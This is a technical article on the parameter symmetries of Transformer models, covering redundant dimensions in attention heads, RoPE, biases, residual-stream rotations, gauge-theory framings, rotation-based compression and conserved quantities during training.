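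### Counting the redundant dimensions

Each head has d_k² + d_v² redundant dimensions, one for each entry of M and N. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and heads of size 64 therefore has

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

of them. This agrees with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a Transformer with 110 million parameters. It is about 1% of all parameters, but 4% of the attention weights.

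The number of heads has a large effect on the proportion. Designers usually set the head size to D/h, so that a layer has 4D² attention weights for any number of heads. The redundancy is then h × 2(D/h)² = 2D²/h. For D = 768, which gives 2,359,296 attention weights per layer, the numbers are:

| Heads | Head size | Redundant dimensions | Functional dimension | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
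| 1 | 768 | 1,179,648 | 1,179,648 | 50% |
| 2 | 384 | 589,824 | 1,769,472 | 75% |
| 4 | 192 | 294,912 | 2,064,384 | 87.5% |
| 12 | 64 | 98,304 | 2,260,992 | 95.8% |

With a single head, half of the weights are redundant because the head's function depends only on the two products. The products have 2D² entries in total, while the four matrices have 4D².

Nathan Henry's *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, proves again that generic attention weights have no hidden symmetries, and derives a formula for the functional dimension. It also tests whether the functional dimension matters in practice by varying the number of heads while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The number of bits the model could memorize per parameter changed with the number of heads. Dividing by the functional dimension instead of the parameter count removed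 most of this variation.

If memory were exactly proportional to functional dimension, attention weights in a single head would store about half as much per parameter as the same number of weights in 12 heads. The experiment supports a relationship of this kind but does not isolate redundancy as the cause, because changing the number of heads also changes how many attention patterns a layer can combine and the maximum rank of each product. The correction is small for models with many heads, since going from 12 to 24 heads raises the functional dimension by only about 2%.

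### What softmax rules out

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, studied attention without softmax, in which the scores themselves serve as weights. The output of one head for token i is then

Σⱼ (x_i A x_jᵀ) x_j B,

a polynomial of degree three in the inputs, so they could use algebraic geometry. For these networks they described the fibres of generic weights and computed the dimension of the set of functions, for any number of layers.

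Removing softmax adds a symmetry. We can double A and halve B, and the output stays the same because each term contains both matrices exactly once. With softmax, doubling A turns the scores 2 and 0 into 4 and 0, which changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02. Halving B cannot undo that because it scales the contributions of both tokens equally, so softmax fixes the scale of each product separately.

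Henry and colleagues also analyzed a single head with softmax and stated a conjecture for deep networks with softmax. Later theorems by Tran and colleagues and by Wang and Wang extended the softmax result to layers with several heads.

### How rotary position embedding shrinks the group

The formulas so far do not depend on the order of the tokens, so a Transformer needs some way to encode positions. The original Transformer added a fixed vector to each token, whose entries are sines and cosines of the position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that adding these vectors does not affect the symmetries. The addition is reversible, so two layers agree on all shifted sequences exactly when they agree on all sequences.

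Many current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the d_k coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate in each plane. The score between tokens at positions m and n becomes

x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where R_(m−n) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens.

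The rotation is now between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M and M⁻¹ are no longer adjacent and no longer cancel. In the example above, the query (3, 1) with the key (2, 5) and the query (4, 1) with the key (2, 3) both gave a score of 11. At a distance where RoPE rotates the query by a quarter turn counterclockwise, the queries become (−1, 3) and (−1, 4), and the scores are 13 and 10, so the change of basis is no longer a symmetry.

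M remains a symmetry if it commutes with the rotations, so that MR_nM⁻¹ = R_n for every distance n. Because the planes turn at different rates, M cannot mix them. Within a plane, the invertible matrices that commute with rotations are those that rotate and rescale, such as

(a, −b; b, a) with a and b not both zero,

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Such a matrix acts like multiplication by the complex number a + bi. With d_k/2 planes and two free numbers in each, the query-key group has d_k dimensions in place of d_k², or 64 in place of 4,096 for a head of size 64. The value-output group keeps all its d_v² dimensions because RoPE does not rotate the values. For the model with 12 layers and 12 heads, the total falls to

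12 × 12 × (64 + 64²) = 599,040.

Wang and Wang give the same reduced group and the drop from d_k² to d_k in a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026). Tran, Bui and colleagues then proved completeness for RoPE under three conditions. All weight matrices must have full column rank, the products W_QR_nW_Kᵀ must be nonzero at every distance n, and no two heads may have the same family of products. If two layers that meet these conditions compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and a transformation in the reduced group maps one layer to the other. They use this result to align trained models.

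Their proof allows each head a separate matrix of scores for every distance. They multiply the equation through by the softmax denominators to get a sum of exponentials of polynomials that is always zero, then use the theory of such sums to show that the heads are independent. At distance zero, a token is paired only with itself, and its score xAxᵀ depends only on the symmetric part of A, so the proof has to recover the rest of A from the other distances.

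In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), the symmetries then apply to each group of heads. All the query heads in a group must use the same M because they share W_K, and their output matrices must use the same N because they share a value matrix. For 12 query heads in four groups, the redundancy falls to a third.

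### Does a smaller group mean more functions?

Tran, Bui and colleagues also conclude that, because RoPE attention has fewer symmetries than plain attention, it can represent a strictly larger class of functions. They write that this helps explain RoPE's popularity.

A count of dimensions supports part of this. Layers with and without RoPE have the same number of weights, but RoPE makes fewer of them redundant. In a layer with 12 heads and D = 768, it raises the functional dimension from 2,260,992 to 2,309,376. But a set with more dimensions need not contain one with fewer, just as most lines in space do not lie in a given plane.

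A single head is enough to refute the inclusion. Suppose a RoPE head computes the same function as a plain head whose query-key product A has rank d_k and whose value-output product is not zero. On sequences that repeat one token, a head outputs xB for any attention weights, so the two heads have the same B. They must then also give the same attention weights, which requires

W_Q R_n W_Kᵀ = A for every distance n other than zero.

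Since A has rank d_k, so do W_Q and W_K, and the equation holds only if R₁ = R₂. But R₂ rotates by twice the angle of R₁, so R₁ ≠ R₂ and no RoPE head of the same size computes this function.

Tran, Bui and colleagues' own independence theorem gives the same conclusion for several heads, because it covers both plain and rotary heads. If a plain layer and a RoPE layer that meet the theorem's conditions were equal, each plain head would have to match a rotary head at every distance, which is impossible when the products have full rank. Neither class contains the other, but they do overlap. For example, heads with W_Q = 0 attend equally to all tokens with or without RoPE.

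In practice the difference may be small over short distances. In a typical head of size 64, the slowest plane turns by about 0.00013 radians per position, or 0.13 radians over 1,000 positions. A query and a key that point the same way in that plane lose less than 1% of their score over this distance. A RoPE head that uses only its slowest planes can therefore approximate a plain head whose query-key product has low rank. The inclusion argument covers only exact equality, so it does not show which kind of attention is more useful.

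### Biases

Many attention layers also add bias vectors b_Q, b_K and b_V to the queries, keys and values, and a bias b_O to the final output. A change of basis transforms the first three together with their weight matrices, so b_Q becomes b_Q M, b_K becomes b_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ and b_V becomes b_V N. Biases also create redundancies that layers without them don't have.

If q_i is the query of token i, with its bias included, the score for token j is

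q_i · (x_jW_K + b_K) = q_i · x_jW_K + q_i · b_K.

The last term is the same for every j. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes, adding the same number to all the scores of a query does not change the softmax output, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The key bias therefore does not affect the layer's function, but the query bias does, because its contribution b_Q · x_jW_K depends on j.

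The value bias matters, but the output bias can replace it. Since the attention weights add up to 1,

Σⱼ p_ij (x_jW_V + b_V) W_O = Σⱼ p_ij x_jW_VW_O + b_VW_O,

and the last term is a constant vector. We can set b_V to zero in every head and add these vectors to b_O. In a layer with D = 768 and the usual head sizes, the key and value biases contribute 2 × 768 = 1,536 redundant dimensions, or 18,432 in 12 layers.

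With RoPE the key bias is no longer redundant, provided the model adds it before the rotation. Its contribution to the score becomes q_iR_(i−j)b_Kᵀ, which depends on the distance between the tokens, so a key bias can make a head attend more at some distances than at others. The value bias can still move into the output bias.

None of the completeness theorems by Tran, Wang and their colleagues accounts for these redundancies. Tran and colleagues' 2024 theorem and the theory in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* are both about attention without biases. The experiments in the latter do include biases, as an extra row in each weight matrix, which amounts to giving every token an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The theorems do not automatically apply to this case, because they assume that the tokens can be any vectors. With a coordinate fixed at 1, two heads whose extended query-key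 products differ only through the key bias compute the same attention weights.

Wang and Wang's formula for the maximal group also omits these shifts, although two of the models they apply it to, GPT-2 and BERT, have key and value biases. For such models, the formula gives a group that is too small, though only by about 1.6% of its dimensions.

The proof of independence outlined above extends to biases. We first remove the key bias and move the value biases into the output bias. The exponent in the proof becomes s = (xA + c)(x − y)ᵀ, where c = b_QW_Kᵀ, and the rest of the argument works for heads that differ in A or in c. Two equivalent layers must then have the same A, B and c in each head, up to the order of the heads, and the same output bias. Because W_K has full column rank, c determines b_Q once we have chosen the basis. For generic weights without RoPE, the only symmetries are therefore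 the basis changes, the reordering of heads, arbitrary changes to the key biases, and transfers between the value biases and the output bias.

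## Symmetries of a whole Transformer, and what the gauge description adds

The completeness theorems for attention treat one layer at a time, with its inputs and outputs fixed. In a full model, the vectors passed between layers are internal, so we can change their coordinates throughout the model without changing its output. In a typical Llama model, this gives more redundant dimensions than the symmetries of all the attention heads combined.

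### One change of basis for every layer

The residual stream carries a vector x of D numbers for each token. The embedding matrix produces the initial x. Each attention layer and each feedforward block then computes an update from x and adds it to x through a skip connection. At the end, an output matrix turns x into scores for the next token.

Suppose we multiply every vector in the stream by an invertible D-by-D matrix R. Every matrix that reads from the stream, such as W_Q, becomes R⁻¹W_Q, and every matrix that writes to it, such as W_O, becomes W_O R. The queries stay the same, because

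(xR)(R⁻¹W_Q) = xW_Q,

and so do the keys and values. The layer's update u arrives as uR, and the skip connection adds it to xR, giving (x + u)R. With a different matrix for each layer, the sum would be xR₁ + uR₂, and no single change of basis could undo that. All layers must therefore share one R.

Normalization restricts R further, because layers read a normalized copy of x. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The root mean square is the length of x divided by √D. An orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) preserves length, so applying it before or after the division gives the same result. A uniform scaling of the stream cancels in the division, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

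The gains are an obstacle. If two coordinates have gains 2 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees turns this diagonal matrix into

(1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5),

which RMSNorm cannot represent, since it has only one gain per coordinate. The usual remedy is to multiply the gains into the matrices that read the normalized vector and set all gains to 1. After that, any orthogonal matrix passes through.

GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of x's entries from each entry. This removes the component of x along the all-ones vector, so R must map that vector to itself or to its negative. With three coordinates, for example, R can rotate the stream around the axis (1, 1, 1). Building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream avoids this restriction, but the rotated network then needs RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm. Tran and colleagues note in *Functional Equivalence in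 Attention* that the full orthogonal symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm networks.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asked which orthogonal matrices remain if the gains stay in the normalization layers and are only reordered along with their coordinates. If no two coordinates have the same gains in every RMSNorm layer, only signed permutations remain, which reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. With LayerNorm, a signed permutation must flip all the signs or none, because flipping only some of them changes the mean. In five public RMSNorm models, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no two coordinates tied in every layer.

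The signs matter when transferring weight changes between models. Sweeney's LoRA adapter, a compact set of trained weight changes, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 0.945 on a sentiment task. After Sweeney applied a signed permutation to the model's coordinates, accuracy was 0.944 with the same transformation applied to the adapter. Reordering the adapter's weights without flipping their signs reduced accuracy to 0.523, about the level of the model without an adapter.

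Sweeney's theorem does not mean that a rotated model lies outside the fibre. Write Γ for the diagonal matrix of an RMSNorm layer's gains. If no gain is zero, we can leave Γ alone and replace each matrix W that reads from this layer by Γ⁻¹RᵀΓW:

norm(xR) Γ (Γ⁻¹RᵀΓW) = norm(x) ΓW,

where norm is the division without the gains. Every orthogonal R therefore gives a symmetry even with the gains in place. Only a signed permutation, however, lets one follow an individual coordinate from one model to the other.

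This trick requires a reading matrix that can change independently of the writing matrices. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its output, so the output matrix cannot be adjusted separately to absorb the change at the final normalization. If the final gains are generic, the only orthogonal matrices that still give symmetries are permutations of the coordinates, with or without a global sign flip.

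### Feedforward blocks and shared heads

A feedforward block is a network with one hidden layer, so we can reorder its neurons. Most Transformers don't use ReLU there, and smooth activations such as GELU have no rescaling symmetry.

Llama models use gated blocks, in which each hidden channel computes

SiLU(x·g)(x·u) d, with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here g is the channel's gate vector, u its "up" vector and d the "down" vector that it writes to the stream. Because u enters linearly, we can multiply it by any nonzero number c and divide d by c without changing the output. In a ReLU network, c would have to be positive. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this symmetry for gated blocks in general. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate vector can't be rescaled this way. For example, doubling the input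 to SiLU from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76, which is more than double.

Gated blocks also have hidden symmetries at exceptional weights. SiLU satisfies the same identity as ReLU, SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Two channels with opposite gate vectors, equal up vectors and opposite down vectors therefore add up to

(x·g)(x·u) d.

This expression is symmetric in g and u, so swapping the two vectors doesn't change the block's output, although no reordering or scaling of channels produces this swap.

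When query heads share keys and values, there are fewer ways to reorder the heads, as well as fewer basis changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer in eight groups of four. Reordering the groups, and the heads within each group, gives 8! × (4!)⁸ orderings, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, compared with 32!, or about 3 × 10³⁵, without sharing.

The same model has 32 layers, D = 4,096, key-value heads of size 128, and 14,336 channels in each gated block. Its known continuous symmetries, leaving out the uniform scaling, are:

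| Symmetry | Calculation | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
| Basis changes in attention heads | 32 × 8 × (128 + 128²) | 4,227,072 |
| Scaling of gated channels | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Scaling of gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |

The last row counts the freedom to multiply a gain by a number and divide the weights that act on its output by the same number. The total is 13.3 million, about 0.17% of the model's parameters, and the rotation contributes 63% of it. Yet according to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization methods, most work on Transformer symmetries has focused on queries and keys within one attention block, and symmetries that couple the layers have been studied relatively little.

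### Is the full group a product over layers?

Wang and Wang state that the symmetry group of a complete model is the product of its layers' groups. Each layer's group contains the basis changes and head permutations of its attention, and the query-key group is smaller if the model uses RoPE. They apply this to a family of architectures that includes GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen.

Every element of this product is a symmetry. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao and colleagues prove that a symmetry of a component is a symmetry of the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the component's weights only through the component's output. An attention layer meets this condition, and changes to different layers don't interfere with each other.

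However, the formula omits some of a model's symmetries. Swapping two feedforward neurons changes no attention weights, so it does not belong to the product. Neither does a rotation of the residual stream, which changes the embedding matrix and every layer together. GPT-2's shared embedding matrix rules out most rotations, but the model still allows a global reordering of the stream's coordinates. The formula makes sense only as a statement about changes inside attention heads. Wang and Wang's companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, uses it this way, calling the group "head-wise" and noting that it leaves the feedforward weights unchanged.

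Even for the heads alone, a complete list of symmetries for one layer may not be complete for a stack of layers, because two models could differ in several layers in ways that cancel only at the output. Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed that such interactions make layer-by-layer checks insufficient for ReLU networks. They contrast this with deep polynomial networks, where checking pairs of neighbouring layers can be enough.

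In 2026, after proving completeness for single attention layers with RoPE, Tran and colleagues wrote that they knew of no complete characterization across the layers of deep models. Two papers from October 2026 supply one for simpler architectures:

- *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) treats attention layers stacked directly on one another. For generic weights, the function determines the product of all the value matrices, and each layer's query-key product once it is expressed in the coordinates of the original input. The theorem covers softmax and other ways of normalizing the scores.
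- *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) treats networks with skip connections and polynomial activations. If the polynomial's degree is at least five, generic weights are the only ones that compute their function, at any depth and width. Without skip connections, even a generic polynomial activation leaves the neuron permutations.

The stack in the first paper has no skip connections, so each boundary between layers allows its own invertible change of basis. Neither paper covers a Transformer with skip connections, several heads and feedforward blocks. For such a model we have a list of symmetries but no proof that the list is complete.

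### Searching for symmetries automatically

Zhao and colleagues' alternative to deriving symmetries by hand is to train a second network to find them. It takes a weight setting and an element of a group, and outputs new weights. The training objective penalizes

- any change in the original network's output as the weights start to move;
- any difference between making two changes in a row and making the combined change;
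- solutions that hardly move the weights at all.

The method approximately recovered the known basis changes in a small linear network and the known rescalings in a small ReLU network. A simpler solver, limited to changes that are affine in the weights, found symmetry groups of up to eight dimensions without being given the dimension.

Researchers searched the feedforward blocks of two pretrained Transformers, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, for the data-dependent symmetries described in the first section, which hold for a fixed text but not for all inputs. When the training objective compared only finite changes, the mismatch between two successive edits and the combined edit in Pythia-1B was 0.321% of the distance the weights moved. Adding conditions on infinitesimal changes reduced this mismatch to 0.058%.

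Counting dimensions shows that there must be many such symmetries. On 16 tokens, a feedforward block of Pythia-1B outputs 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 numbers, but its two matrices hold 33.5 million weights. Nearly all independent directions in weight space can therefore leave the output unchanged to first order. The search adds an explicit, learned rule for moving along some of these directions.

The search has found no new symmetry of a pretrained Transformer that holds for every input. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search covers only smooth families of changes with a group structure chosen in advance. It would miss an isolated weight setting that computes the same function but lies far from the original weights.

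### Gauge symmetry in physics

Moving the zero point of a potential changes its value by the same amount everywhere. In electromagnetism, the potentials can also change by different amounts at different points in space and time, and every measurement still gives the same result as long as the changes fit together in a certain way. Physicists call such a point-by-point redundancy a gauge symmetry. The potential serves as a connection, a rule for comparing quantities at neighbouring points. If following this rule around a closed loop does not lead back to the starting value, the connection has curvature. In electromagnetism, the curvature is the electric and magnetic field, which has measurable effects.

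Weight symmetries, like gauge symmetries in physics, are redundancies in the description, because they change the weights without changing the function the network computes. They are also local in a sense. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai, 2024) calls the rescaling of a ReLU neuron local because it affects only the weights attached to that neuron.

### Networks as spacetimes

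Hashimoto and colleagues aim to describe the symmetries of different architectures in one framework. They start from neural ODEs, networks in which a differential equation replaces the separate layers. The input is the state x at time 0, which evolves according to dx/dt = F(t, x), and the output is the state at a final time T. In the simplest case, dx/dt = w(t)x, w affects the output only through its integral. For example, w = 1 and w = 2t both multiply the input by e between times 0 and 1.

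In general, one can bend the paths from input to output in any smooth way that keeps their ends fixed and does not reverse the direction of time. The paper's first theorem states that all infinitesimal changes to F that preserve the network's function come from such deformations of space and time, which are also the gauge symmetries of Einstein's theory of gravity. If F is linear in x, the weights transform by the same formula as the fields in the theories of the nuclear forces. A second theorem matches the rescaling of ReLU networks with such deformations, and the paper extends the analysis to Transformers.

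The theorem on neural ODEs goes beyond the symmetry groups of ordinary networks, but it allows F to be any smooth function. A real neural ODE computes F with a network of fixed size, which usually cannot compute the deformed F. The theorem therefore doesn't classify the weight symmetries of a neural ODE. For feedforward networks, it gives a rescaling symmetry that was already known.

Van Nierop uses the gauge description to explain the role of skip connections. If every skip connection has its own matrix G, each layer can have its own basis, because G can translate between one basis and the next. In an ordinary Transformer, every G is the identity, so all layers must share one basis. In physics terms, this restriction partially fixes the gauge.

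The gauge description clearly shows why the residual stream has just one rotation. It doesn't produce new functions, as van Nierop's count confirms, since the added matrices bring exactly as many redundant dimensions as parameters. We can choose the bases one after another so that every G becomes the identity, and the skip connections form no loop around which curvature could remain.

Van Nierop argues that removing redundant parameters would save computation. He counts as redundant 1.3% of the parameters in GPT-2, 0.7% in GPT-2 XL and 0.3% in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The GPT-2 figure includes rotations that the model's shared embedding matrix rules out. For LLaMA, his formula gives 201 million redundant dimensions, but RoPE reduces this to about 118 million. He also argues that flat directions add computation without helping training find a good minimum. However, gradient steps from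 equivalent weights can change the function at different speeds, so removing the redundancy could still change how a model trains. He proposes research into whether random starting weights fall into separate topological classes, some of them cut off from the best solution.

### Moving along and across an orbit

Wang and Wang's fibre-bundle paper turns to the space of orbits, called the quotient space. Each point of this space stands for a whole set of weight settings that the head-wise group connects. For generic weights, the orbits fit together smoothly, with the quotient space as the base and the orbits as fibres over it. (This is the geometric meaning of "fibre": here each fibre is a single orbit.)

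We can split any small step in weight space into a part along the orbit, which leaves the function alone, and a part perpendicular to it. For example, suppose that the loss depends on two weights a and b only through their product, and take a = 1 and b = 2. The orbit runs in the direction (1, −2), and the gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Adam, the usual optimizer for Transformers, starts with a step that changes both weights by the same amount, such as (1, 1). This splits into

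(1, 1) = (1.2, 0.6) + (−0.2, 0.4),

where the first part is perpendicular to the orbit and the second runs along it.

A plain gradient never has a part along the orbit, because the loss is constant there. For queries and keys, this is the identity

W_QᵀG_Q = G_KᵀW_K,

where G_Q and G_K are the gradients with respect to W_Q and W_K. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) derives it from the basic rules of matrix calculus and relates it to Wang and Wang's geometry. Both sides equal W_QᵀZW_K, where Z is the gradient with respect to the query-key product. Neither the identity nor the split needs fibre bundles, though the split is useful for optimizers. *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, for instance, uses it to treat the two parts of an update differently. The identity also underlies conserved quantities in training.

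Wang and Wang make a similar point about the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This inverse doesn't exist for attention layers, because the matrix is zero along the orbits. They therefore restrict the step to directions perpendicular to the orbit. The pseudoinverse, a standard substitute for the inverse of a singular matrix, gives the same step if the matrix is zero only along the orbits.

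Wang and Wang's result on curvature does require a connection as well as a group. Suppose we change a model gradually, always moving perpendicular to the orbits, until it computes its original function again. The weights may not return to their original values, much as a car can end up beside its starting position without its wheels ever sliding sideways. Wang and Wang prove that the curvature behind this effect is generically nonzero. Two sequences of updates can therefore produce models with the same function but different weights, and these models may diverge with further training. The paper's experiments check the consistency of the geometry, so they do not establish how much the effect matters in training.

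A third paper, *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026), relates this curvature to the bispectrum, an algebraic quantity that the symmetries leave unchanged. It proves that curvature bounds the energy of the bispectrum from below under a linear approximation of the model. In tests with 4 to 24 heads, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, so it can fail outside that approximation. The list of symmetries alone would not provide this relation between two invariants.

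Wang and Wang also use it to test model equivalence faster than purely algebraic methods do. For single attention layers with generic weights and no biases or RoPE, the completeness theorem already gives a simpler exact test. Two such layers are equivalent if and only if their heads have the same pairs of query-key and value-output products, in some order.

### Rewriting the model in invariant quantities

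François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose to avoid redundant variables from the start. They take their inspiration from the dressing field method in physics, which combines fields into quantities that a gauge change does not affect. For a Transformer, they suggest three replacements:

- The inner products between token vectors replace the vectors themselves, because a rotation of the residual stream doesn't change them.
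- The query-key and value-output products replace the four matrices of each head.
- Updates without a component along the orbits replace ordinary training steps.

They argue that such a model could be easier to optimize and interpret, but they report no measured gains in speed or accuracy. They do not claim that Transformers have gauge symmetries in the sense of field theory. They allow only orthogonal changes of basis for queries and keys, although any invertible matrix works.

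Removing redundancy this way does not necessarily make a model smaller. For D = 768 and heads of size 64, a head's W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 entries, with 4,096 redundant dimensions. Their product has six times as many entries, 589,824, and its rank must be at most 64. The difference in size is a good reason to keep W_Q and W_K separate.

### Compression by rotation

The best-known practical use of the residual rotation is in compression, and it did not require gauge theory. In 2024, Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues introduced two methods, SliceGPT and QuaRot. Both move the normalization gains into neighbouring matrices, as Sweeney describes, and then rotate the residual stream. The rotation does not change the network's function, so the loss of accuracy comes only from the compression that follows.

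SliceGPT chooses the rotation by principal component analysis, so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation in the data. It then deletes the last coordinates and the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices. The best rotation differs from layer to layer, so SliceGPT inserts a matrix into each skip connection to translate between bases. Van Nierop later described the same device as an enlarged gauge symmetry.

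QuaRot prepares a model for quantization, which stores numbers with only a few bits each. A single large entry is a problem there, because it forces a coarse grid on all the others. A suitable rotation spreads it out. For example, one orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½ turns

(8, 1, −1, 2) into (5, 2, 4, 5).

The largest entry falls from 8 to 5, so the grid spacing can shrink in proportion. The rotation of the stream is multiplied into the neighbouring weight matrices in advance, so this part adds no computation when the model runs.

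SpinQuant, also from 2024, learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. Others have since used rotations to merge models. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses rotations for private inference. It combines a rotation of a Llama model's residual stream with a reordering of the channels in its gated blocks.

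## Conserved quantities: theory tested against training runs

Because the gradient has no component along an orbit, gradient descent in infinitely small steps would keep certain combinations of weights at their initial values. Actual training takes finite steps on random batches of data, usually with weight decay, so these combinations drift, and theory can predict part of this drift.

### A gradient perpendicular to the orbit

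If the weights move along their orbit with velocity u, the network's function stays the same, and so does the loss. The loss's rate of change is g·u, where g is its gradient, so g·u = 0. This is true at every weight setting and for any data, including each individual batch.

For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v, the rescaling symmetry multiplies w and b by α and divides v by α. As α increases from 1, the weights start to move in the direction (w, b, −v), which gives

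w·g_w + b g_b − v·g_v = 0.

Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, each weight's velocity is minus its gradient. Therefore

d/dt (|w|² + b² − |v|²) = −2 (w·g_w + b g_b − v·g_v) = 0,

so the neuron keeps the difference between its squared incoming weights, bias included, and its squared outgoing weights.

For the neuron 3 relu(2x + 1) this difference is 4 + 1 − 9 = −4. For 6 relu(x + 0.5), which computes the same function, it is 1 + 0.25 − 36 = −34.75. Gradient flow preserves both values, so the two neurons can never reach the same weights. Along the orbit of such a neuron, the difference rises steadily from minus infinity to plus infinity as α grows. The initial difference and the function the neuron computes after training therefore determine which of the equivalent settings training reaches.

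Permutations and sign flips give no such law. We can't swap two neurons or flip a sign by a small amount, so there is no direction u for the gradient to be perpendicular to. These symmetries only relate the gradient at one weight setting to the gradient at another, usually distant one.

### Queries and keys

In an attention head without position encoding, small basis changes of the queries and keys move the weights in the directions (W_QX, −W_KXᵀ), where X can be any square matrix of the head's size. The gradient is perpendicular to all of them, which gives the identity from the previous section:

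W_QᵀG_Q = G_KᵀW_K.

Under gradient flow,

d/dt (W_QᵀW_Q) = −(W_QᵀG_Q + G_QᵀW_Q),

d/dt (W_KᵀW_K) = −(G_KᵀW_K + W_KᵀG_K).

The two right-hand sides are equal by the identity and its transpose, so W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K stays constant, and so does W_VᵀW_V − W_OW_Oᵀ by the same argument.

For a head of size 64, the conserved query-key matrix has 2,080 independent entries, but the symmetry group has 4,096 dimensions. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) explains the difference. A symmetry direction yields a conserved quantity if it is the gradient of some function of the weights, which here requires the generator X to be symmetric. An antisymmetric X rotates the weights. The loss gradient is perpendicular to that rotation too, but this doesn't keep any additional combination of weights constant. Rotating the residual stream,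 the largest continuous symmetry of a Llama model, also adds no conserved quantity of this kind, at least if all normalization gains are 1.

RoPE allows only rotations and rescalings within each plane of query and key coordinates. The rescalings give one conserved quantity per plane, the sum of the squared query weights for that plane minus the sum of the squared key weights. A head of size 64 therefore has 32 such quantities.

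*Your Query Is My Key* checks the gradient identity numerically. The largest mismatch was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, and the identity held at every step of a small training run. The identity holds for any optimizer because it concerns only the gradient, but the conservation law also requires the weights to follow that gradient in tiny steps.

### Balanced layers

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves the ReLU law for every hidden neuron of a deep network. It also proves the matrix law for any two adjacent layers with no activation between them, using the same relation between gradients as for queries and keys. Summing the ReLU law over a layer's neurons shows that the difference in squared norm between adjacent layers stays constant. If all layers start small and then grow, they must end up with nearly equal norms.

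Du and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, which they trained for 10,000 small steps on 1,000 data points. In one run, the squared norms of the three weight matrices started at about 0.1 each and ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. In another, they started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. Exact conservation would have kept the differences in the second run at 9 and 0.9, whereas the final norms give 9.85 and 0.19. The drift was therefore less than 1 while each norm grew by about 45. (The paper's text puts the differences in the first run below 0.14, which does not fit these final norms.)

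### Finite steps, weight decay and momentum

The drift comes from the finite step size. When a ReLU neuron takes one step with learning rate η, the terms proportional to η cancel because of the perpendicular gradient, and its conserved quantity changes by exactly

η² (|g_w|² + g_b² − |g_v|²).

Suppose the loss has slope 1 with respect to the output of 3 relu(2x + 1) at x = 1. All three weights then have gradient 3, and a step with η = 0.01 changes the quantity from −4 to −3.9991.

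Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out how such changes accumulate for three symmetries:

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number | weights from one neuron to all outputs of a softmax | their sum |
| Scaling | weights that feed batch normalization | their squared norm |
| Rescaling | incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron | difference of their squared norms |

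Batch normalization standardizes a neuron's total input over each batch, so scaling the incoming weights has no effect on the output. With weight decay of strength λ, the sum in the first row shrinks as e^(−λt), where t increases by η with each step. The difference Q in the last row follows

Q(t) = e^(−2λt) Q(0) + η ∫ e^(−2λ(t−s)) (|g_in|² − |g_out|²) ds,

with s running from 0 to t. The squared norm follows the same formula with |g|² in the bracket.

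Kunin and colleagues compared these formulas with measurements from VGG-16, trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes). The main runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 images, and weight decay of 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. In the version with batch normalization, which has 18 million parameters, the formulas cover 12,751 combinations of weights. The theoretical and measured curves matched almost perfectly.

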